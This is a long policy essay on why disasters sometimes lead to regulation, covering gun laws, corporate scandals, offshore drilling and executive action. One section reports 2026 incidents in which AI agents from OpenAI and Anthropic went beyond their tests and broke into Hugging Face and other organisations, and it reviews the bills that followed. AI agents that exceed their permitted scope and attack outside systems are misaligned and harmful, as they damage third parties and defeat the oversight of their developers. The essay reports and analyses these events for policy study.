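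This contrasts with Baxter-King's finding that mass shootings hardly moved opinion on guns, which fits the theory. But the experiment measured opinions in the same survey in which people read the article, so it does not show whether the effect lasted even a week. The figures for strong supporters compare the same readers before and after, without subtracting any change in the control group. With about 1,000 people per country, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between left and right. The article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, and Culpepper and colleagues acknowledge that this may have angered readers as much as the original scandal. A higher importance rating also does not mean that anyone will choose a senator on the issue, which is what gave gun owners their influence in 2013.

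The book's cases also had mixed results. One success is the April 2010 Senate hearing where Carl Levin questioned Goldman Sachs about emails in which its staff disparaged securities they were selling to clients. Republicans had been filibustering the Dodd-Frank Act, and Culpepper told Grossmann that their opposition gave way within days because nobody wanted to defend Goldman on television. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, nearly everyone agreed that its founder was guilty of fraud. But left-leaning outlets blamed weak regulation, while right-leaning ones blamed a dishonest Democratic donor, and their audiences drew different lessons. Evidence that Exxon's scientists had accurately predicted global warming in the 1970s increased support for climate regulation among Democrats but not Republicans.

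Lee concedes that a study of every corporate scandal would probably find only a small average effect on regulation. He and Culpepper deliberately chose scandals that led to reform, to learn how that can happen, so the book cannot be used to estimate how likely the next scandal is to produce a law. Karpf, a media scholar who admires the book, objects that it relies on news organisations to publicise scandals. He points out that billionaires now own or control many of them, including CBS, whose program *60 Minutes* did much of this work, and the social network X. Culpepper and Lee discuss the problem in their last chapter, though Karpf finds their remedies half-hearted.

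Europe has stricter laws than the United States, even though in the experiment American opinion moved at least as much as British opinion and American readers came to see the issue as more important. Culpepper attributes the difference to timing and institutions. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that technology companies had shared users' data with American intelligence. The European Parliament was then considering the European Union's general privacy law, which lobbyists had been weakening through amendments, and public anger pushed members to make it much stricter. President Obama's officials were also working on a privacy bill, but the agency Snowden had exposed belonged to their own government. By the time they finished a draft, the Commerce secretary was trying to repair relations with technology companies, and the weakened bill satisfied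 neither the companies nor privacy advocates.

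## The AI security incidents of 2026 and the response in Congress

The preemption dispute that held up the privacy bills is also holding up a federal AI law. In July 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human supervision, broke into a real company's systems during a test. Members of both parties introduced bills two days after the agents' developer admitted the break-in. By early December neither chamber had voted on any of the main bills.

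### The breach and the disclosures that followed

In mid-July, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share AI models, data and code, reported an intrusion. On 21 July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that its systems were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased model when the agents went beyond the test and attacked Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that works with AI companies to study their models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

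Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and disclosed a fourth incident in September. OpenAI also revealed that its agents had probed US government websites. Several similar incidents in a short time can help a bill, but no one died in these, and they caused none of the grief that followed Sandy Hook or the 737 MAX crashes.

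### Two House bills

On 23 July two bipartisan pairs of House members introduced bills on frontier models, the most capable AI models. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led the House's AI task force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act.

Both pairs of sponsors had started on their bills before OpenAI disclosed anything about the breach. The draft text of the first bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated 13 July. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered at the time. As Kingdon would expect, the sponsors already had their proposals, so they could act within two days.

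The Kill Switch Act would require the largest AI companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After such an incident, the department could order a shutdown. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order. The bill went to the House Homeland Security Committee, where it remained in late November.

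The FRONTIER Act is broader, and its duties grow with the size of the company:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and pay for a yearly independent audit.
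- Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an outside verifier, licensed by the department, to assess their safety measures continuously.

The Commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

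As with delegated certification at Boeing, the company would choose and pay the outside verifier. The verifier would be more independent than Boeing's own engineers, though, because the department could revoke its licence if it stopped being independent of the industry. The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and neither had acted on it by early December.

### Would the Kill Switch Act have reached the breach?

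Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the act would have applied to the incident that brought it attention. The answer depends on several definitions.

1. **The company.** The act covers a company that offers an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. OpenAI would almost certainly qualify through its older products.
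2. **The model.** Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties, which would leave out the unreleased model. The text may be broader than that. It defines a covered technology only by its training cost, which must exceed $100 million, so a company that qualifies through one product may have duties for its unreleased models too.
3. **The incident.** A covered incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws.) OpenAI said the breach happened during an internal evaluation that prompted the models to look for ways to break into systems. On that description the act would not apply.
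4. **The counter-argument.** Red-teaming under the bill has to take place in a controlled environment, and agents that are attacking another company have left it. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the test was still running.

A court could accept either argument at the last step. The department could not settle the question itself, because the bill lets it revise the definitions of covered companies and covered technology but not the definition of a covered incident.

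Even if the act had applied, it would probably have changed little in July. OpenAI made its announcement well within the 15 days, and the department can issue an order only after it decides that an incident has occurred. The act would matter more if a company kept quiet or refused to stop.

The exclusion makes sense because companies need to provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, and a duty to report every alarming result could discourage them from running those tests. A narrower exclusion would protect testing just as well, for instance one that ended when a system affected a computer outside the test.

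The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) fits the breach better because it counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, with no exception for testing. The bill does not define the phrase, but agents that break into another company during a test seem a fair example. Its emergency powers also cover models used internally, though the breach was probably too small to meet the threshold for an order.

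### The Senate talks

The most important negotiations were in the Senate, where Majority Leader John Thune worked on a bill with Ted Cruz, the chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Thune's involvement mattered because he could bring a finished bill to the floor.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays the bill's terms, which Reuters had obtained from congressional aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. These terms could have changed, since the senators published no text.

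Cruz said the aim was to prevent catastrophes involving biological or nuclear threats, although hacking had brought the subject to the Senate's attention. The main disagreement was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat and the lone holdout on the 2022 privacy bill, was not part of the talks. She opposed a light approach and did not want a weak federal standard to preempt state laws.

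*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill within a week, but they did not. On 15 September Thune said he was unsure whether it would get "any traction" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). The same day the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would cause the United States to lose its lead over China. President Trump had called the warnings about AI a "hoax". Johnson also signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past the election.

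Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, tried another route with a bill that would have the Energy Department set up a program to test advanced AI systems and assess the risk of incidents, including loss of control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to put "a little more process around it". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes a letter in which the two senators asked their leaders for a vote and cited the attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms". The bill had not received a vote by early December.

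Solender links much of September's activity to public warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, who feared that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The breach and the warnings came within two months of each other, so it is hard to say which influenced members more. The warnings may have made a narrow bill on hacking harder to pass by shifting the debate to human extinction, which divided members far more than whether companies should secure their tests.

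By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement yet and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The negotiators needed both parties because of the Senate's 60-vote threshold, but the proposal stopped before any vote because they could not agree on its text.

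### The accord, the hearing and the liability bill

That same day Trump and six technology executives signed a White House accord on AI safety. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report, names the executives as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord is voluntary, relies mainly on measures such as internal and external safety audits, and leaves room for later regulation.

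Companies can start on a voluntary accord at once, and the six signers include the developers whose agents caused the incidents. But no one can enforce it. Blumenthal pointed out that companies that were only "morally bound" could decide not to be bound any longer (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

Blumenthal was speaking on 30 September at a hearing on rogue AI agents before a Senate homeland security subcommittee that Hawley chairs. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that agents could now complete tasks that take human experts days. Agents work so fast and in such numbers that people often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies use other AI systems to watch them. Painter asked for more public reporting of incidents and of how well safeguards work, and several senators agreed. The hearing ended without agreement on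 next steps.

Hawley used it to argue that AI companies should be liable for their products like any other manufacturer. By the next day, he and Chris Murphy, the Connecticut Democrat who had negotiated the 2022 gun law, had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the bill's two main rules. The existing federal law against hacking would cover anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer that knew, or had reason to know, that its agents could hack would face criminal and civil liability if it did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

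This bill is the closest match to what happened in July. A company that tests its agents' hacking ability knows they may have it, so the dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. But liability applies only after the damage is done, and courts could take years to decide what "reasonable" means. In mid-November, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed the bill among proposals for the next Congress to take up.

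### The dispute over state AI laws

As with privacy, companies want a single national standard, and states have given them reason to worry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that there were 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that most of this is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the group assumed. That makes the figure a weak argument, but the complaint about conflicting rules is stronger. The association's head, Matt Schruers, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it.

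In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denying some federal broadband money to states whose laws his administration considers onerous. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) says the president has no power to cancel state laws. Pressure can still lead states to weaken them. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

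The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Although the clause says "new," the sponsors' summary describes it as aimed at laws that California, New York and Illinois had already written. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their general laws. The June draft would have limited preemption to three years, but the summary of the bill as introduced gives no time limit.

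Some thought three years would be too long, including Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, who said at a panel on 1 December that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He wanted Congress to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states to handle matters such as deepfakes and fraud. Schruers and Alan Butler, EPIC's director, disagreed about the rest, but Butler said that a federal law matching the strongest state protections could provide a common standard.

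On 19 November Trahan published a new outline that would change her bill's federal standard from a maximum to a minimum, so that states could set stricter rules. It can be hard to tell which state laws are stricter than the federal one. Suppose federal law gave a company 15 days to report any loss of control, while a state gave it three days but counted only incidents that injured somebody. The state's deadline would be shorter but its rule would cover fewer incidents, so someone would have to decide whether it was "more protective".

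### What the states and the European Union have adopted

The existing binding rules began before the breach. California's SB 53, from September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act summary of 21 July lists Illinois's SB 315 alongside these two laws. OpenAI made its announcement the same day, so the breach is very unlikely to have inspired SB 315 either.

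These laws give the public more information, but they may not cover an incident like the one in July. Under California's law, companies must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI probably did not have to report the breach. The federal bill that would override California's law is stricter on this point.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further than any of the state laws. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, restrict them or have them withdrawn from the European market, and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. These powers took effect three weeks after the breach, on a date legislators had set two years earlier. The Union has also been loosening parts of the act, and in July it postponed the duties for high-risk AI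 systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or later.

### The lame-duck session

After Democrats won both chambers in November, Lieu said Congress could pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ended. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November. The post will give him influence over the agenda in January, but Johnson still controlled the schedule in December. Lieu has said he is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

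Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes by the start of December. The bill would then lose its Republican lead author, a problem because Democrats will still need Republican votes in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

Democrats have not agreed on who should write an AI law, and the bills of 2026 are spread over several committees. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reported that John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a Senate select committee on AI to bring the work together. Some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against a similar House panel to protect their own authority. Cruz also opposed taking the issue away from existing committees, although he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the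 next Congress.

All the pending bills will lapse on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. It is too early to call the response a failure, since the breach was about five months old in early December. Congress took almost 17 months to pass a law after the Exxon Valdez spill and 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash. But those laws followed large public harms, while supporters of an AI law can so far point to a break-in at a company that most voters had probably never heard of.

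## Executive orders and agency rules in place of legislation

Presidents often turn to executive orders and agency rules when a bill stalls after a disaster. President Obama did this on guns a month after Sandy Hook and on offshore drilling less than six weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. President Trump did it after a gunman killed 58 people at a Las Vegas music festival in October 2017. Congress can rarely undo such an action while the president who took it is in office, because he can veto a repeal.

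Executive action can also suit legislators, who avoid a difficult vote, and the people a law would have restricted. After the Las Vegas gunman used bump stocks, Wayne LaPierre of the NRA wanted the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) rather than Congress to deal with them, because a new law might "fuzz the line" and restrict semi-automatic weapons as well, according to WHDH's *Feinstein*.

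There are four main ways to undo such an action:

- A new president revokes the order, or has an agency rewrite the rule.
- Congress repeals a recent rule under the Congressional Review Act.
- A court finds that the agency lacked the power or did not justify its decision.
- The agency leaves the rule on the books but stops enforcing it or grants many exceptions.

| Action | Time in force | What happened |
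|---|---|---|
| Drilling moratorium, first version | 25 days in 2010 | A judge blocked it |
| Drilling moratorium, second version | 3 months in 2010 | The Interior Department lifted it early |
| Gun-record rule | 41 days in 2017 | Congress repealed it |
| Well-control rule, 2016 version | About 3 years | The Trump administration loosened it |
| Well-control rule, 2019 version | About 4 years | The Biden administration tightened it |
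| Bump-stock ban | Just over 5 years, 2019–2024 | The Supreme Court struck it down |
| AI order | Just under 15 months, 2023–2025 | Trump revoked it |

### Reversal by the next president

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It followed a year of public alarm after the release of ChatGPT, but no disaster prompted it. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial production for national defence, to require developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share their safety test results. The FRONTIER Act of 2026 uses the same threshold.

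Biden's administration also asked Congress to legislate. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it, according to WFTV, but Congress did little. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports a regular requirement but had not finished it when Biden left office.

Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's AI order, which Republicans said held back innovation, and he revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do this without any rulemaking. If the Commerce Department had finished its rule, undoing it would have taken longer. The new administration found the department's AI Safety Institute useful, so it renamed the institute and kept it testing models under voluntary agreements with companies.

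### Repeal by Congress

After the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, Congress told federal agencies to send the gun background-check database any records they held on people barred from owning guns. After the Sandy Hook shooting, Obama ordered agencies to do this more thoroughly, and the Justice Department decided that they had to include records on some people receiving disability benefits from the Social Security Administration.

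According to the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control, Mental Incompetency, and Social Security Administration Final Rule*, the Social Security Administration meant to report adults below retirement age who received benefits mainly because of a serious mental impairment and whose benefits it paid to someone else on their behalf because it thought they could not manage the money. The agency expected to report about 75,000 people a year. They would have lost the right to buy or own a gun unless they could show that they were not dangerous.

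The agency published its final rule on 19 December 2016, nearly four years after Obama's instruction and a month before Trump took office. This left the rule open to repeal under the Congressional Review Act, which a new Congress can use against rules from the last months of the old one. In 2017 that period went back to about mid-June 2016. If the agency had finished the rule by May 2016, when it had only just proposed it, repeal would normally have taken 60 votes in the Senate.

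The House voted 235 to 180 for repeal, the Senate voted 57 to 43, and Trump signed the resolution on 28 February 2017. The agency had until December 2017 to start reporting, so it never sent any records. The repeal bars it from issuing a similar rule.

Groups well outside the gun lobby also opposed the rule. The ACLU (2017), a civil-liberties group that accepts reasonable gun regulation, told senators that no data linked needing help with money to gun violence. It also objected that ordinary agency staff would make the decision and that people would have no meaningful chance to contest it before losing a right. The National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, had opposed the idea since 2013 and welcomed the Senate vote (*NCD Applauds Senate Action on SSA NICS Rule*, 2017).

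Supporters answered that the Department of Veterans Affairs had long reported veterans under a broader standard, and that people could appeal. The procedural objection still seems strong. Like the background-check amendment, the rule would not have prevented Sandy Hook.

### Defeat in court

A court can object to how an agency reached a decision, or it can find that the agency lacked the power to make it. An agency can often fix the first problem by redoing the decision. The 2010 drilling moratorium and the bump-stock ban show how much this difference matters.

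On 28 May 2010 the Interior secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months. Companies that served the rigs sued, and on 22 June a federal judge in New Orleans, Martin Feldman, blocked the moratorium. He accepted that the department could suspend drilling but thought it had not explained why the failure of one rig justified stopping the others. The department's case was weaker because experts who had reviewed its safety report said the report wrongly implied that they supported the moratorium.

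The well was still leaking when Judge Feldman ruled. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* criticised him for ignoring the emergency and paying little attention to Congress's wish that the department suspend drilling when the environment was at risk.

Salazar withdrew the moratorium and on 12 July issued a nearly identical one with a longer explanation, so the injunction interrupted the suspension for only 20 days. Feldman held the department in contempt and ordered it to pay about $530,000 of the companies' legal costs, according to Legal Planet's *Fifth Circuit reverses Gulf of Mexico moratorium contempt ruling* (2012). A divided appeals court reversed the contempt ruling. Feldman's (2010) order had barred enforcement of the moratorium "dated May 28, 2010", and did not clearly forbid a new one. By the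 time of the reversal, the dispute was over money, because Salazar had lifted the second moratorium on 12 October 2010, some weeks early (Baker Donelson's *Department of Interior Choreographs a Creative and Strategic Ballet Through the Moratorium*).

The bump-stock ban failed because ATF lacked the power to impose it. Federal law bans most machine guns, which it defines as weapons that fire more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock uses the rifle's recoil to bounce the trigger against the shooter's finger, so the rifle fires very fast, but the trigger still resets between shots. Welty recounts in *Supreme Court* that ATF had decided more than ten times that these devices were legal.

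After the Las Vegas shooting, members of both parties introduced bills to ban bump stocks. Trump said a new law was unnecessary and told ATF to act (Reason's *Supreme Court Upholds the Rule of Law*). Dianne Feinstein, who had sponsored one of the bills, warned that a rule "could be tied up in court for years" (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Feinstein on Bump Stocks*). ATF's acting director agreed that a statute would be better.

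ATF reversed its position on bump stocks, and from 26 March 2019 owners had to destroy them or hand them in. Michael Cargill, a Texas gun dealer, surrendered two and sued. He lost twice before a full appeals court ruled in his favor, as did the Supreme Court on 14 June 2024, by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a rifle with a bump stock is not a machine gun because the trigger still functions once for each shot. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that it works like one because the shooter pulls the trigger only once.

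Justice Samuel Alito, who voted with the majority, wrote that Congress could still change the law, and perhaps would have done so already if ATF had kept to its earlier view. Four days after the ruling, Senate Republicans blocked a bill that would have restored the ban. Many of them had supported the ban when Trump issued it, but several now called the vote an election-year stunt (ABC News' *Republicans block bill to outlaw bump stocks for rifles*).

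Alito may have been right that ATF's rule kept Congress from banning bump stocks by statute. Congress probably had its best chance to pass a ban in late 2017, when the Las Vegas shooting was recent and even the NRA accepted some regulation, and the rulemaking gave Republicans a reason to wait. But Republican leaders had not scheduled a vote on any of the bills, so Congress might have done nothing even without the rule. In that case, the rule gave the country a five-year ban it would not have had. Feinstein was right that the rule would face lawsuits, but the ban mostly stayed in force while they went on.

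### Less room to reinterpret old statutes

When Congress passes no new law after a disaster, agencies have to find authority in laws written for other purposes, often decades earlier. Three Supreme Court decisions have made this harder.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of great economic and political importance. It ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not rely on a rarely used part of the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation away from coal.

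*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided two weeks after the bump-stock case, overturned *Chevron* deference. Under that rule, which dated from 1984, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. Judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. In 2019 an appeals court in Washington declined to block the bump-stock ban, partly because it thought the definition ambiguous and ATF's reading reasonable. After *Loper Bright*, a court could not uphold a rule on that ground.

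In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the court held that the six-year limit for suing over a rule starts when the rule first harms the person suing, not when the agency issues it. A company founded in 2024 can therefore challenge a rule from 1994. Dvoretzky, Rider-Longmaid and colleagues (2024), in *Prequel to Loper Bright Shows What Decisions May Look Like After Chevron’s*, expect the two 2024 decisions to change litigation over regulation for years.

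Agencies still have some room to regulate. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld, 7–2, an ATF rule that treats some kits for building guns at home as firearms, although The Regulatory Review's *The Court Reaffirms that Agencies Cannot Rewrite Laws* (2024) had suggested that the bump-stock ruling might threaten other ATF rules that redefine terms in old gun laws. Congress can also explicitly give an agency discretion, which courts will still respect. *Loper Bright* constrains deregulation too, since a new administration can no longer loosen a rule simply by adopting another reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

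The AI order used a 1950 law on defence production to require regular safety reports from software companies. A court might well have doubted that the law allowed this, but Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question.

### The well-control rule and its waivers

The main safety rule to follow Deepwater Horizon took six years. In April 2016 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) brought its requirements for blowout preventers and well control together, and tightened those on well design, cementing and monitoring. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* traces what happened next:

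1. In April 2017 Trump ordered a review. BSEE proposed changes a year later and adopted them in May 2019, saying the original had created unnecessary burdens.
2. In January 2021 Biden told agencies to reconsider the rules of the Trump years. BSEE proposed a partial reversal in September 2022 and adopted it in August 2023.
3. In 2025 the Interior Department ordered BSEE to suspend, revise or rescind the 2023 rule (BSEE (2025)). The bureau proposed a revision in February 2026.

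Undoing a rule this way took each administration more than two years, whereas revoking the AI order took a day. The changes also got smaller. BSEE under Biden accepted that many provisions of the 2019 rule helped keep drilling safe, and restored only some of the requirements that rule had removed. The 2026 proposal would give companies 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed blowout preventer. They would also no longer have to send BSEE the qualifications of the outside experts who certify their equipment unless it asks for them. Each revision takes some effort from the industry and the regulator, but the basic requirements have lasted ten years.

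A rule's enforcement is harder to track than its text. By the time of the 2019 revision, BSEE had reportedly granted 1,700 waivers from the 2016 rule, which shows that a rule can have much less effect than its text suggests. The number alone does not show that the bureau had given up on enforcing the rule, because offshore regulations let a company use another method if it is at least as safe.

Non-enforcement is also hard to challenge, because courts generally will not review an agency's decision not to act on a violation. Passing a statute gives little protection against non-enforcement. In January 2025 Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce a law that banned the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, although Congress had passed the law with large majorities and the Supreme Court had just upheld it.

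### Executive actions that lasted

Some executive actions last for years. In October 2010 the Interior Department required offshore operators to run formal safety-management programs, based on a standard written by the American Petroleum Institute. In 2025 BSEE was planning to adopt a newer edition of the standard with additional risk-management measures, even though the president wanted fewer rules for the industry. The agencies created by splitting the old drilling regulator stayed separate for 15 years, and the changes the FAA required to the 737 MAX are still in place.

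Companies had already paid to comply with these actions, so repeal would save them little. The industry had itself written the standard for the safety programs. The Volcker Rule, which kept costing banks money, faced much more pressure for revision. But age alone does not protect an order. President Johnson's 1965 order that federal contractors take affirmative action against discrimination in hiring lasted 59 years, until Trump revoked it on his second day back in office.

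### Should executive action be easy to reverse?

*Justice Thomas Reverses President Trump's Executive Overreach in Cargill v. Garland*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a mostly conservative and libertarian legal blog, points out that when both parties agree on a policy, they normally pass a statute. It objects that Trump chose to ban bump stocks and ATF then found a reading of the law to support the ban. If a president can make a policy without Congress, it seems fair that the next president can end it. Supporters of gun control who regret losing the bump-stock ban might welcome the same principle when a president loosens gun rules.

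The argument is weaker when an agency is carrying out a duty that Congress imposed. The 2007 law required agencies to report records, so the Social Security Administration could argue that it was only following the law. But Congress can also decide that an agency has misread its instructions, as majorities of both chambers did in 2017.

Rules that are easy to reverse also discourage compliance. A company that expects a rule to be repealed after the next election has good reason to delay spending money on it, and a safety measure that takes four years to install may never be finished. Voluntary commitments, such as the White House AI accord of 2026, are even weaker than these rules.

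## Blaming individuals instead of the system

The remedy, whether it comes from Congress or an agency, depends on what people think caused the disaster. If they blame a reckless or wicked person, the obvious response is to punish that person and leave the rules alone, but if they blame the way an industry works, punishment looks inadequate and new rules look necessary. Companies and officials whose practices are in question therefore have a reason to blame an individual. Somebody blamed an individual in most of the American cases, but this explains less about why regulation failed than one might expect. Sometimes the individual really was to blame.

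### Causal stories and framing contests

The political scientist Deborah Stone called such explanations "causal stories" in Political Science Quarterly (1989). She sorted them by whether someone acted deliberately and whether anyone intended the result. The table adds the usual response to each kind.

| Kind of cause | What happened | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Nature or bad luck did the harm | Relief for the victims |
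| Intentional | Someone knowingly did harm | Punishment and compensation |
| Inadvertent | Someone acted deliberately but did not intend the harm | Training, warnings or safety rules |
| Mechanical | A machine, or people following a routine, carried out somebody else's plan | A new design, or blame for the designer |

The same event can often fit several of these categories. A textbook chapter, Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*, lists floods as accidents, but flood damage also depends on who built houses on low ground and who let them. Someone who wants stricter building rules has to persuade people that the damage was not just bad luck. In Stone's view, each side in such a dispute acts as if it were looking for the true cause while trying to make its own explanation the basis of policy.

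In *Crisis exploitation*, Boin, 't Hart and McConnell call disputes over the cause of a crisis framing contests. Both the government and its critics try to escape blame, gain political strength and defend policies they already favour. Officials generally do better if the public blames something outside their policies, such as a freak event or a rogue company, while critics do better if the public blames the policies themselves.

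People can also choose what to blame based on the remedy they already prefer. A week after the Sandy Hook school shooting, Wayne LaPierre of the NRA blamed violent video games and the lack of a national database of mentally ill people, and called for armed police in every school. None of this would have restricted gun owners in general. Gun-control groups likewise blamed the weapons they already wanted to ban.

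### The mentally ill gunman

In an online experiment in May and June 2012, six months before Sandy Hook, researchers tested how such explanations affect opinion. They analysed answers from 1,797 Americans. One group read nothing, and the others read one of three short news stories about the same mass shooting, by a person with a serious mental illness who used a large-capacity magazine. The first story described only the shooting, the second added a proposal to keep guns from people with serious mental illness, and the third added a proposal to ban large-capacity magazines.

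Among people who read nothing, 71 percent supported the restriction on mentally ill people and 48 percent supported the magazine ban. A story about only the shooting raised support for both. Mentioning the proposed ban raised support for it further, but mentioning the proposed restriction did not, perhaps because so many people already agreed with it. All three stories made readers less willing to work with or live near someone with a serious mental illness.

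A story about a disturbed gunman therefore did not turn readers against a rule about weapons. The experiment shows little else about blame, because every version mentioned both the gunman's illness and his ammunition magazine. A direct test would give some readers a story only about his illness and others one only about his weapon. The researchers also measured opinions immediately, so they could not tell whether the effects lasted.

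The belief that mental illness causes gun violence is common and mostly wrong. A 2013 survey cited in *Mental illness and reduction of gun violence and suicide* found that 46 percent of Americans thought people with serious mental illness were far more dangerous than others. According to *Using search engine data to gauge public interest in mental health*, people with a diagnosed psychiatric disorder account for only about 4 percent of violence in the United States. The belief is more plausible for public mass shootings, since the gunmen at Virginia Tech in 2007, Tucson in 2011 and Aurora in 2012 all appeared to have a serious mental illness. But very few people with such illnesses ever attack anyone, so a diagnosis is a poor predictor of who will become a gunman.

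Metzl and MacLeish note in *Mental Illness, Mass Shootings, and the Politics of American Firearms* that the idea of the "deranged" loner often accompanies the claim that gun control would not prevent another Newtown. After the Sandy Hook shooting in Newtown, however, news coverage shifted from blaming individuals toward blaming lawmakers. *Media Agenda Setting Regarding Gun Violence before and after a Mass Shooting* compared 89 news pieces from before the shooting with 286 from after it. The share that held individuals responsible for gun violence fell from 63 to 32 percent, while the share that held lawmakers responsible rose from 30 to 66 percent. Mentions of background checks rose from 19 to 55 percent. The Senate still rejected the background-check amendment, so its failure is hard to attribute to news coverage that blamed only individuals.

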